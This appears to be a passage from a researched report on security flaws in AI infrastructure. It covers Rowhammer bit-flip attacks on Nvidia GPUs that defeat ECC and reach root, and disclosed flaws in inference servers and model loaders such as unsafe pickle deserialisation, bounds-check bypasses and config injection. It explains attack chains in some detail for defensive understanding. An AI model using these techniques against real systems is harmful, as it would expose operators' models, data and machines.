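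Studies of known security flaws cannot supply the missing percentage, because they leave out ordinary bugs, but they do show what kinds of mistake are common. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, examined 251 disclosed flaws in 18 AI software projects. The most common patterns that recurred across projects were:

- requests that exhaust a server's resources (16 flaws)
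- ways round access controls (13)
- tricking a server into fetching an address the attacker chose (11)
- unsafe deserialisation when loading a model (9)

These problems are familiar from other software. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 295 security advisories, in which the most common weakness was code injection, where a program runs an attacker's input as code. It found no type of programming mistake specific to language models. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025), a study of 529 flaws in 77 projects, places more emphasis on "LLM-specific attack surfaces". The two findings can both be true, because an old mistake, running untrusted code, can occur in a step specific to machine learning, such as loading a downloaded model.

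### Flaws that earlier testing missed

A successful test shows that a flaw exists and is reachable in the tested version and set-up, but not how often attackers use it. GRIEF's results came from servers the researchers ran themselves, and the number of bugs it found depended partly on how long they ran it.

A test that finds no flaws does not show that a program is safe. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found that flaws in the packages that language models depend on had typically existed for 56.2 months before anyone disclosed them, a figure that excludes flaws that are still unknown.

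*Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites an analysis of vLLM and Transformers, a popular model library, in which the projects' existing tests had missed most of the bugs. The leading cause, at about 40%, was incorrect use of programming interfaces.

Fixing a flaw in one program may leave the same flaw in another. Dong and colleagues built a tool that starts from a known flaw and uses AI agents to look for equivalent flaws in similar projects. Given eight known flaws and 20 projects to search, it reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real. One was in ms-swift, a program for training models, where a user could cause unsafe deserialisation much as in LLaMA-Factory, a similar program. The two programs reached the unsafe deserialisation through different code paths, so a search for copied code could have missed the connection.

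GRIEF's published tests did not include llama.cpp, one of the most popular programs for running models on personal computers. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, August 2026) reported ten vulnerabilities in it.

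## Laboratory tests: Rowhammer bit flips on Nvidia GPUs

Rowhammer exploits a weakness in memory chips, so fixing every software bug on a machine would not stop it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed in tests that an attacker could use it to flip bits in the memory of Nvidia GPUs. The attacks could damage a model, and some had more serious effects.

### Why repeated access flips bits

DRAM, the usual kind of working memory, stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read or write any part of it. Each activation makes a little charge leak from cells in nearby rows, and thousands in quick succession can drain a cell enough to flip its bit. The attacker never accesses the damaged row and needs permission only to use rows near it.

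Charge also leaks without any attack, so the memory regularly refreshes every row, which restores the charge. An attacker has to do the damage between one refresh and the next. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, measured a refresh period of 22 milliseconds on the RTX A6000, an Nvidia workstation card with GDDR6, a type of memory made for graphics cards. Memory chips divide their rows into banks, and activations within a bank must be about 45 nanoseconds apart. This leaves room for

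22 ms ÷ 45 ns ≈ 490,000 activations

per bank between refreshes. That is far more than an attacker needs. When Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, tested four cards, the lowest number of activations that flipped a bit was between 12,300 and 15,800, depending on the card.

Memory makers therefore add a defence called target row refresh, in which the chip tracks rows with many recent activations and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers get round it by also activating decoy rows, which fill the chip's limited record. But the decoys use up time, and the 2025 attack divided its activations equally among all the rows it used, or roughly 16,700 per row in each refresh period. This was only just enough to flip the most fragile cells, which probably explains why the early attacks on GPUs produced so few flips.

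### Why page tables are a better target than weights

A flipped weight can ruin a model, but a flip in a page table can give the attacker access to everything in memory.

Programs use virtual addresses, which the hardware translates into physical locations using a page table, the record of which pages of memory a program may use. Each entry contains the number of a physical page and a few settings, such as whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the computer's main memory. Ordinary programs cannot write to page tables, because a program that could would be able to give itself access to any page of memory.

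Suppose an entry in the attacker's page table points to page 5, or 0101 in binary. If Rowhammer flips the third bit, the entry becomes 0111 and points to page 7. The attacker's program can now use page 7 without permission. If that page holds another user's data, the attacker can read or change the data. If it holds part of the attacker's own page table, the attacker can rewrite the entries and reach all of the GPU's memory. Most of the skill in these attacks lies in arranging memory beforehand so that the flip points the entry to a useful page.

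A GPU can also access main memory, where the operating system keeps its own data. An IOMMU restricts the GPU to the areas the operating system has opened to it. Without an IOMMU, an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can point them at any part of main memory.

### How ECC handles one, two or three flips

Error-correcting code (ECC) adds check bits to the stored data. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit in a chunk of memory and detects two, but it can miss three. A toy version stores four copies of each bit, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If the memory holds 0000:

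- One flip might produce 0100. This is closer to 0000 than to 1111, so the circuit restores 0000.
- Two flips might produce 0110, which is equally far from both. The circuit can report an error but cannot repair it.
- Three flips might produce 0111. This is closer to 1111, so the circuit "repairs" it by flipping the last bit too, and the program receives a 1.

Real codes use far fewer check bits, but they rely on the same property: any two valid patterns differ in at least four places.

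Nvidia does not publish its error-correcting code. Lin and colleagues inferred from the errors they caused that each 16 bytes of data has one byte of check bits. An error-correcting code with eight check bits can guarantee detection of every double flip for at most 120 data bits, but 16 bytes contain 128, so either the real layout is different or a few double flips escape detection.

### From a ruined classifier to a root shell

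In all the GPU attacks described here, the attacker must run a program on the GPU but needs no special privileges. Someone who can only send prompts to a chatbot therefore cannot carry them out.

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, which has its own memory rather than sharing the main processor's. A team at the University of Toronto hammered four memory banks on an RTX A6000 with ECC off and found eight bit flips, at least one in each bank. Even these few flips are useful to an attacker because the same cells flip repeatedly, so the attacker can find them first and then try to get a victim's model placed in that memory. The team assumed that several users take turns on the same GPU.

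Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) tested five well-known image classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet50. A single flip in the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight lowered accuracy by between 56% and 80%. On the project's website, they report that accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1% in the worst case. These results confirmed the simulations' predictions on a real GPU.

Two attacks in spring 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, targeted page tables instead. According to TechSpot, GDDRHammer came from researchers at UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech and gave kernel-level access on Linux machines. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) quotes GDDRHammer co-author Andrew Kwong, who says that the attacker gains "arbitrary read/write access to all of the CPU's memory". GeForge did largely the same. Both attacks required the IOMMU to be off, which is the default in many computers' BIOS settings.

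The Toronto group's next attack, *GPUBreach*, did not need that condition. It ran on an A6000 with ECC off and the IOMMU on. The researchers used a bit flip in a page table to gain control of the GPU's memory, then demonstrated several uses for that control.

One was the theft of a language model's weights and of secret keys from a cryptography library that runs on the GPU. Many bit-flip attacks require the model's weights, which this kind of theft could supply.

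Another was sabotage that left the weights unchanged. The researchers altered a single branch instruction, which selects the code to run next, in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to 0%, and the change affected different models because they all used the same library. An operator who compared the weights in memory with the original file would find no difference. In the notation used earlier for robustness certificates, F differs from f even though w′ equals w.

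Finally, the researchers obtained a root shell, a command line with full control of the computer. The IOMMU did not stop this because the GPU's driver has to share some areas of main memory with the GPU. The driver is privileged and uses the data there without strict checks. By corrupting that data, the researchers made the driver write to memory outside the shared areas. This last step exploits the driver, so stricter checks there might block it even if bits still flip.

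The same method also works when the GPU isn't shared, if the machine's only user runs an untrusted program.

### GPUThor's extra flips

ECC would have stopped all of these attacks, because the flips were too sparse for two to fall in the same chunk of memory. GPUThor, published in August 2026, produced many more flips.

The Toronto researchers found that the GPU merges some repeated requests for the same row, which wastes an attacker's effort, and they found a way to prevent this. They also found that the chip's defence acted much less often than earlier work had assumed. They could therefore spend more of each refresh period activating the rows that cause bit flips and less activating decoys, which raised the number of useful activations from about 16,700 to 110,000.

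They tried the old and new methods on four workstation cards with ECC off, hammering four banks on each card for 24 hours per bank:

| Card | Flips, 2025 method | Flips, GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,000 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,000 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,000 |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,000 |

The per-gigabyte figures are extrapolations, since the four A5000 banks tested hold only about a quarter of a gigabyte. They seem reasonable, because banks on the same card gave broadly similar results. For the A5000, 377,000 flips per gigabyte is about 44 per million bits. Abumandour and colleagues found about 37 per million in the DDR4 main memory they tested, so this GPU's memory is at least as prone to bit flips as a weak module of ordinary memory.

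The paper's most quoted figure, up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks, compares results from two different cards. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) shows that it divides GPUThor's 377,552 flips per gigabyte on the A5000 by GPUHammer's 16 per gigabyte, which came from an A6000. On the same card, GPUThor's advantage ranged from 143 times as many flips on the A5000 to 2,602 times as many on the A6000.

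This is still a large improvement, and it made attacks on page tables much faster. An attacker has to find a flip in one of the bits that hold the page number. On the A6000, finding one took more than 20 hours with the old method, while the whole attack took 1.1 minutes with GPUThor. ECC was off in this test too.

### A day of hammering with ECC on

More flips matter to ECC because of how quickly pairs become common. Suppose n flips land at random among N chunks of memory. The expected number of chunks with two flips is about

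n² ÷ 2N,

so ten times as many flips give a hundred times as many pairs.

One bank of the A6000 holds 128 megabytes, or about 8.4 million chunks of 16 bytes. With ECC off, GPUThor caused an average of 14,311 flips per bank. The formula gives 14,311² ÷ 16.8 million, or about 12 pairs per bank, and the researchers counted an average of 13. The 2025 method caused five or six flips per bank, for which the formula gives roughly two pairs per million banks.

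Lin and colleagues tested GPUThor against ECC only on the A6000, which they hosted themselves, because the cloud provider did not let them turn on ECC for the other three cards. The Hacker News reported the first results in August. In one day, hammering one bank produced 11 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one silent corruption.

The 11 detected errors are close to what the formula predicts. They occurred about once every 2.2 hours, and each one aborted every program on the card and left it unusable until someone reset it. The researchers cite an average repair time of 0.3 hours for a computer in a GPU cluster, so the attack would make the machine unavailable for 0.3 ÷ (2.2 + 0.3), or about 12% of the time. Each crash would also erase any unsaved work, and a training job that saved its progress every three hours would often crash before the next save.

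The silent corruption came from three bit flips in one chunk. As in the toy example, the circuit treated them as a single-bit error and flipped a fourth bit, so the program kept running with four wrong bits.

Triple flips should be much rarer than double ones. If flips were scattered at random, an A6000 would have about one chunk with three flips in every 140 banks. Finding one so soon may have been luck, or weak cells may cluster. The A5000 had two triple flips in four banks with ECC off, which is also more than random scattering would predict and is weak evidence for clustering.

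The November 2026 version of the paper extends the test to four banks. It reports 94 detected errors, or 23.5 per bank per day, twice the rate in August, and estimates that the machine would be unavailable 22.7% of the time. It still reports only one silent corruption, so the evidence that GPUThor can cause an error ECC misses comes from one location on one card, though the researchers could reproduce the error.

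### What monitoring would have seen

An operator would almost certainly have noticed the 11 detected errors, because each one crashed every program on the card and the driver logged its location. After each detected error, the card replaces a row with a spare, and it has eight spares per bank. The ninth error, which came within 18 hours, set a flag that makes the card eligible for replacement under Nvidia's returns policy. Lin and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could use GPUThor to get a new card for free.

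The count of corrected errors would have risen too, because most of the flips were single-bit flips that ECC repaired. A healthy card should have few corrected errors, so a sudden rise is a useful warning. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops rising.

The silent corruption would have left almost no trace. The card recorded it as a corrected error, adding at most one to an already high count. It caused no crash and used up no spare row. Nvidia's cards do not log the position of corrected errors, so nobody could have checked the damaged data afterwards. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) warns that on a card running a model, such an error could be "a wrong weight nobody will find". That is possible, although most random changes to a model's weights do little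 harm.

A careful attacker would also avoid the crashes. Lin and colleagues found the positions of damaging double and triple flips without triggering the flips in any group at the same time. Their search took about four days on the A6000 and relied on detecting when the card corrected single flips, so the corrected-error count should rise during the search even though nothing crashes. An alert based on that count seems more useful than one based on crashes, which might come only after the attacker has succeeded.

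### Did anyone get a root shell with ECC on?

Published accounts differ on what GPUThor achieved with ECC on. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, says that the researchers could not demonstrate running code of their choice and only claimed that it was possible with ECC on. The Next Web reports that GPUThor gave a root shell on all four cards with ECC on.

Neither matches the paper, which reports gaining root with ECC enabled, but only on the A6000. The Next Web may have combined two experiments, since the researchers attacked page tables on all four cards with ECC disabled. It also wrongly reports 387 double flips and two triple flips with ECC enabled, when those are the totals for the four cards with ECC disabled.

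The researchers gained root in two ways. In one, the silent triple flip let them use the method from *GPUBreach* because the attacking program never crashed. This worked with the IOMMU on. They had only one such flip, but it was in a suitable position.

They could also use detected double flips, which were much more common. Of the 94 in the November version, 26 were in suitable positions. After detecting an error, the GPU keeps running programs for about 10 milliseconds before shutting them down, and the damaged data remains usable during that time. The attack needed less than one millisecond to change the operating system's record of the attacker's privileges, so the attacker kept root after the GPU crashed. This method required the IOMMU to be off. The attacker also needed the record's address in main memory, which the researchers assumed an attacker could get by other known methods.

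| Attack | ECC | IOMMU | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, 2025 | Off | Not involved | Accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1% |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge, 2026 | Off | Off | Access to main memory |
| GPUBreach, 2026 | Off | On | Root shell |
| GPUThor, using a detected double flip | On | Off | Root, with one address assumed |
| GPUThor, using a silent triple flip | On | On | Root |

The attack is difficult, as Root's article says. It took four days of preparation, and the test with ECC on assumed that the attacker had sole use of the card, which makes its memory layout easier to predict. Other users' programs could make the final steps harder. But the last stage took less than two minutes, and the article's statement that the attacks "aren't successful" is wrong.

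### Nvidia's advice and the cost of following it

Nvidia published its first notice on GPU Rowhammer on 9 July 2025, according to a Register report shared on a research computing mailing list (Nussbacher, 2025, *Nvidia warns its GPUs*). Nvidia urged customers to turn on ECC and cited the GPUHammer researchers' finding that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". It also said that the risk varies with the memory device, platform, design and settings (The Hacker News, 2025). Turning on ECC was sound advice at the time, because nobody had yet produced two flips close enough together to defeat it.

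The second notice came on 21 August 2026, four months after the researchers had told Nvidia about GPUThor. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarises it for the people who run its machines. Nvidia now advises customers to:

- turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, and check that the IOMMU is working
- watch for corrected and uncorrected errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows
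- review which users and programs share a GPU
- use data-centre products where they need more assurance

OSG adds that ECC alone is not a complete defence and that a driver update alone cannot fully fix the problem. The flaw has no CVE identifier, so a security team that relies on CVE lists could miss it.

Nvidia says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route from the GPU to the rest of the computer. The GPUThor results support only the weaker claim of limiting it. With ECC and the IOMMU both on, the common double flips no longer led to root, but the researchers still gained it with a rare triple flip. An attacker would probably have to search many banks to find a suitable one.

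On cards with GDDR6 memory, ECC also takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. A company that rents out GPUs therefore has slightly less to sell on every card. Someone whose large model only just fits in memory might need a smaller model or a second card.

*GPUBreach* found two cloud providers, which it did not name, that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. The provider used for *GPUThor* also left ECC off and did not let customers turn it on. Amazon and Google let customers turn ECC off on GPUs in their virtual machines, according to *GPUHammer*. These examples are too few to show how often providers leave ECC off, but they show that some customers cannot assume their provider has followed even Nvidia's 2025 advice.

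Hardware changes would help more than changes to settings. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error-correcting codes that can handle several flips, and memory that counts how often a program activates each row, so that the chip can refresh neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Neither is available as an update for existing cards.

### GPUs with HBM memory

Most large AI systems run on data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. *GPUBreach* reported no known Rowhammer attack on such GPUs, and later tests have not produced one. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on one gigabyte of memory in an A30, a data-centre GPU with an older version of HBM, and found no bit flips. According to CyberInsider (2026), Nvidia says that the same patterns caused none on the HBM2e devices tested.

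Rowhammer can also flip bits in HBM. The GPUHammer paper cites tests in which researchers flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, not many more than the GDDR6 cards needed. They used special test equipment that gave them direct control of the memory, whereas an attacker on a GPU has to work through its caches and get round the chip's defence.

The tests found no flips on the A30, but they may have missed some, because the researchers developed their patterns on GDDR6 cards and a different defence may need different patterns. On the A6000, a change of method raised the count in four banks from 22 flips to more than 57,000.

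Results differ even among cards with similar memory. GPUThor caused no flips on the A10, a data-centre card from the same generation as the A6000 that, according to OSG, also uses GDDR6. The paper's main text says that every card of this kind was vulnerable, but its appendix lists the A10 among those without flips. GPUThor also failed on all the newer Ada Lovelace cards the researchers tried, although TechSpot includes that generation among those GDDRHammer affects. Differences in memory supplier, defences or attack pattern might explain these results. An operator therefore cannot tell from the memory type alone whether a card is safe.

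Lin and colleagues did not cause any bit flips on the A100, a widely used data-centre GPU with HBM. They claim only that the A100 uses the same strength of ECC, so a triple flip could get past it if one occurred. There has been some confusion about this, with The Next Web relaying a report that GPUThor's privilege escalation could still work on the A100.

### Large AI clusters

These experiments show that an attacker who can run a program on certain workstation GPUs can take over the computer. They provide much less evidence about the clusters that companies use to train and run the largest models, partly because those clusters mostly use HBM.

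The attacker must first run a program on the right GPU. A company that trains a model on its own cluster may have no outside users, though it may still run downloaded code. An attacker who gets a different GPU for each job would also have to search for weak cells each time. GPUThor can do this in under a minute with ECC off, but with ECC on the search could take days, longer than many jobs would run.

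Data-centre GPUs also limit the damage from detected errors, though not from undetected ones. The A100 and later models can stop the affected program alone, whereas the tested workstation cards had to stop every program. Repeated crashes would therefore disrupt other users less.

Nobody has tested what GPUThor would do to a large training run. The accuracy tests all used models that had already been trained, mostly small image classifiers. Training adjusts the weights continually, so it might repair a small error, but one enormous value could spread through the calculations and ruin the run. The effect would probably depend on which bit flipped and when.

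Both *GPUBreach* and GPUThor cover attacks on only a single computer. An attacker with root on one machine in a cluster could read its models and any passwords or keys stored there, and might use those credentials to reach other machines. Whether that worked would depend on how the operator had set up the network, which a Rowhammer test on one card cannot measure.

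## Disclosed flaws: inference servers and model loaders

Most of the serious flaws disclosed in inference servers and model loaders since 2024 require much less access than Rowhammer does. They come from memory corruption, unsafe deserialisation or missing authentication, where an interface does not check who is connecting. The worst cases often combine missing authentication with one of the other two.

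### Memory checks that did not run

Programs usually prevent buffer overflows with a bounds check, which confirms that data will fit in the memory set aside for it. In several recent flaws, the program had such a check, but an unusual input bypassed it.

One of these flaws was in llama.cpp's RPC server, an optional component that lets several machines share the work of running one model. The machines send each other tensors, the arrays of numbers that models calculate with. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains that the server skipped its bounds check when the destination of a copy was a tensor with no elements. The server still made the copy, and the sender could choose an address outside the permitted area. An attacker could use this to crash the server or run code on it.

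Exploiting the flaw, CVE-2026-137567, requires a connection to the RPC server but no login. Faisal gives its severity as 9.8, while ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives 9.3 on version 4 of the CVSS scale, which calculates scores differently. The maintainers fixed it in build b12658 on 24 November 2026, two days before the security company VulnCheck disclosed it. People who run llama.cpp on a single machine and have never started the RPC server are not affected. The project's documentation had already called the component "fragile and insecure" and warned against using it on an open network.

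The same component had a similar flaw in April. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that the server skipped all bounds checks on a tensor when one field in its description was zero. That flaw also scored 9.8, and the maintainers fixed it in build b8492. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026), the fix rejected the zero field but left other fields in the message unchecked. The GitHub report about those fields closed automatically because nobody had responded. Faisal counts the November flaw as the component's third critical one in about five weeks. Fixing one special case at a time does not seem to be working, probably because the server still lets clients supply raw memory addresses.

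A similar flaw in vLLM came from a change in PyTorch. Some vLLM users send prompts as embeddings, the numbers a model converts words into. These can arrive as sparse tensors, which save space by listing only the non-zero values and their positions. If a tensor is meant to have 1,000 entries but lists a value at position 5,000, the software has to reject it. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* explains that PyTorch 2.8.0 turned off checks for such errors by default and that vLLM's own checks were inadequate. A malformed tensor could crash the server and might let the attacker run code. OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) gives a severity score of 8.8 because the attacker needs some access, though not much. vLLM 0.11.1 fixed the flaw.

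Another vLLM attack used a flaw in a media decoder, as Xiao and colleagues had done with Caffe in 2017. It could also get past address randomisation, which Stevens and colleagues had turned off for their demonstration. When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned an error message containing an address from its own memory. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, this leak reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight. The attacker could then exploit a buffer overflow in a JPEG 2000 decoder to run code.

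An attacker could exploit this vLLM flaw just by sending a server that ran a video model a link to a malicious video. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) notes that a default vLLM installation has no authentication, and that the attack was still possible on servers that required an API key. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1.

Some memory flaws harm only availability. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes one that let unauthenticated users exhaust a vLLM server's memory through its support for Nemotron-VL, a model that accepts images. Other users could lose service, but the flaw did not overwrite any data.

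### From one request to control of a Triton server

Triton is Nvidia's inference server, which can run models from many frameworks. In May 2025 the cloud security company Wiz reported a chain of three flaws in Triton. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains how an attacker with no login could start with an ordinary request and end up controlling the server.

Suppose the photograph service described earlier uses Triton's Python backend. One part of the backend receives each photograph, and a separate process loads and runs the model. The two exchange data through shared memory, an area that any program on the machine can open if it has the right permissions and knows the area's name. The name is long and random, which makes it hard to guess.

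The attacker first sends a very large request. The backend cannot make enough room for it and returns an error message that includes the full name of the private memory area.

Triton also lets users place their inputs and outputs in shared memory, which is faster than sending large arrays over a network. The user gives Triton the name of the memory area to use, but Triton did not check whether that area belonged to the user, so it accepted the name of its own private area. An attacker who supplied that name could then read and change the area's contents through normal requests.

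That area holds the backend's internal messages and its pointers, the memory addresses of other data. By changing a pointer, the attacker could make the backend read or write outside the area. Wiz described this as a path towards remote code execution but did not publish the final steps.

An attacker who ran code on the server could harm each part of the photograph service:

- **Weights.** The process that runs the model has to be able to read its weights, so the attacker could copy them. Wiz lists model theft among the possible results. The same access would probably let the attacker change the weights too.
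- **Inputs.** The attacker could read the photographs that other people upload, or replace them before they reach the model. On a server running a language model, these would be users' prompts.
- **Outputs.** The attacker could change the label after the model has produced it, as in the earlier example of the misread digit.

The attacker might not need to run code to affect inputs and outputs. The backend uses shared memory for inference, so access to the private area may have been enough to read or alter some of the data passing through it. Wiz does not report testing this.

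Nvidia released version 25.07 on 4 August 2025, 81 days after Wiz's report, and operators had to update both Triton and its Python backend. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) scores the out-of-bounds write at 8.1. CVSS scores each flaw separately, so it can understate the severity of a chain like this one. An error message that reveals the name of a memory area would look minor on its own.

Shared memory remained vulnerable after the update. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23329* (2025) describes another flaw that let an attacker find and access the Python backend's shared memory, and lists a crash as the effect. The flaw had a severity score of 7.5, and Nvidia fixed it in version 25.08.

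Triton had other serious flaws that summer. A notice from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, lists a stack overflow that an attacker could cause with specially made web requests. Such an overflow corrupts the memory a program uses to keep track of its current work. The flaw scored 9.8. The notice refers readers to Nvidia's August 2025 bulletin for the fixed versions.

### Why a pickle file can run code

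Programs often need to save an object, such as a trained model, and rebuild it later. Simple formats such as JSON store only plain data, including numbers, text and lists. Python's pickle format can store almost any object by saving instructions for rebuilding it.

One of those instructions tells Python to call a named function with particular inputs. A legitimate file might use it to create an array of the right shape before filling in the numbers. A malicious file can name a function that runs commands on the computer, and Python will call it. The attacker does not need a bug in pickle, because the format is designed to call functions.

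Malicious code in pickled data runs while Python is still rebuilding the object, so a program cannot make the data safe by inspecting the result. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains that LMDeploy, another inference server, checked a message's type only after pickle had decoded it, by which time any malicious code would have run.

The LMDeploy flaw had a severity score of 9.3. The attacker could also make the server connect to a machine of the attacker's choice to receive messages, so a firewall that blocked only incoming connections would not have been enough. *CVE-2026-76850*, a guide to fixing the flaw, recommends version 0.16.0, which uses JSON instead of pickle.

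### Model files and the settings that come with them

Many PyTorch models come as pickle files, so loading one from a stranger can run the stranger's code. A model download usually includes other files, which can also be dangerous.

Hugging Face hosts more than a million models, and many developers load them with its Transformers library. The library's *trust_remote_code* setting is off by default, which is supposed to stop a model from running its own Python code. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes CVE-2026-4372, a flaw that bypasses this protection.

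The flaw was in how the Transformers library handled a model's configuration file, which lists ordinary facts such as the size of the model's vocabulary. The library copied every entry in the file into its own settings, so the file could change an internal setting that selects the code for the attention calculation. An attacker could point that setting to a package on Hugging Face's site, and the library would download and run it even if the model's weights were harmless.

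The malicious code would have the same privileges as the person loading the model, so it could read or change any models, training data and passwords available to that person. GCVE (2026) describes the flaw as "critical" but scores it 7.8, which is only "high", because the victim has to load the model. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026.

GCVE lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, whereas Pluto Security lists only 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, because earlier versions lacked the code that made the attack work. Pluto Security traced the code in detail, so its range is more likely to be right.

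Pluto Security also counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix. Far fewer people were at risk, because automated systems download the same software repeatedly and the attack required an optional package called *kernels*, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto Security argues that this requirement "concentrated rather than reduced" the risk, because the package is common on GPU servers with valuable data. The requirement may well have concentrated the risk on those servers, but it also reduced the number of systems exposed.

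A related flaw affected LightGlue, a model for matching points between images. GCVE (2026) reports in a separate record that Transformers 5.2.0 read the *trust_remote_code* setting from the model's configuration file. An attacker's file could therefore override the user's decision not to run outside code.

Protect AI's *Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a flaw in ONNX, a widely used system for exchanging models between frameworks. One function downloaded a model as an archive and unpacked it without properly checking the file names inside, so a malicious archive could overwrite files outside the intended folder. An attacker could use this to change training data or add a login key.

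### How one mistake spread between servers

Inference servers often consist of several programs that send each other messages. Many use ZeroMQ, a messaging library with a Python function that receives a message and decodes it with pickle. In 2024 the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack used this function on a network connection with no authentication, so anyone who could connect could send a message that ran code on the server.

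Oligo Security then found nearly identical code in other projects, and its *ShadowMQ* traces much of it to copying. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server had borrowed code from both.

| Project | Flaw | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer, safe engine the default |
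| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on who sent each message |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with MessagePack |

DigiconAsia lists severity scores of 9.3 for Llama Stack, 8.8 for TensorRT-LLM and 8.0 for vLLM, and notes that vLLM's older engine remained vulnerable. Oligo scores the TensorRT-LLM flaw at 9.3. When Oligo published its report in 2025, SGLang had only incomplete fixes, and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve had none. An attacker who exploited one of these flaws could steal models and secrets from the server or use its GPUs to mine cryptocurrency.

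The mistake continued to appear after the report. NVD's *CVE-2026-26220 Detail* describes LightLLM 1.1.0 and earlier passing network data straight to pickle. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) describes the same combination of ZeroMQ and pickle in an SGLang backup feature, with a score of 9.1. The LMDeploy flaw followed in August 2026.

LMCache, a program that lets several copies of vLLM share a KV cache, came next, in October. In one mode, it runs as a separate server. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that a single message to this server could run code, because the server unpickled the message before checking its type. JFrog, which found the flaw, rated its severity 9.8 out of 10. The flaw affects versions from 0.3.9, released in October 2025, a year after Meta had removed the same mistake from Llama Stack.

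An attacker who controlled the LMCache server could probably read or change data derived from users' prompts. Shi and colleagues had shown that this can lead vLLM to answer one user with another user's data. The model's weights are in vLLM's own processes, so stealing them would usually require another step.

No fix was available when JFrog disclosed the flaw on 7 October. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists version 0.5.6 as the fixed release on 16 October. That version replaces pickle with a form of MessagePack that accepts only approved data types. The official containers also no longer run LMCache as root, so a future flaw in it should give an attacker less power. Because the new version changes the message format, operators will probably have to simultaneously update all the machines that share a cache.

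The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user opened six other security reports about LMCache, some of which allege that one customer can read another's cached data. The maintainers had not confirmed the reports when The Hacker News published its article.

### How internal interfaces become reachable

Other machines cannot connect to a server that listens only on its machine's local address, as Ollama does by default. If the server listens on every address, they can connect unless a firewall blocks them.

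Developers often start with every part of a server on one machine, where a local address is enough and a login seems unnecessary. As the model or the number of users grows, the operator spreads the work over several machines and has to open the interface to the network. The interface still has no login, because its designers expected only trusted programs to use it. The flaws in llama.cpp's RPC server, LMDeploy, LightLLM and LMCache were all in features for spreading work between machines or processes.

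Operators can also open an interface without meaning to by copying an example configuration. LMCache listened only on the local address by default, but the project's example for Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, made it listen on every address.

Keeping the interface off the public internet helps, but an attacker may already control another machine on the internal network. Faisal points out that these networks are often broader than operators realise. Someone who breaks into a poorly protected test machine might then be able to connect to the inference server without a password.

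### What the remedies leave exposed

The best-known remedy for malicious model files is safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face. A safetensors file begins with a list of its tensors' names, shapes and positions, followed by the raw numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so loading the weights does not run code, as loading a pickle file can.

Safetensors protects only the weights file, so it would not have stopped the attack on Transformers, which used the configuration file. It also does not show that the weights are free of backdoors, since an attacker can save a backdoored model in any format.

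Code that reads a data-only file can also have bugs. GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, stores data rather than pickle instructions. A report posted to Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, describes six flaws in the code that reads it, including missing limits on item sizes. The report lists the same date for discovery and publication, so the maintainers had little chance to respond first. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports that the ten llama.cpp vulnerabilities found by Tokarev and Itach also included critical memory-safety flaws.

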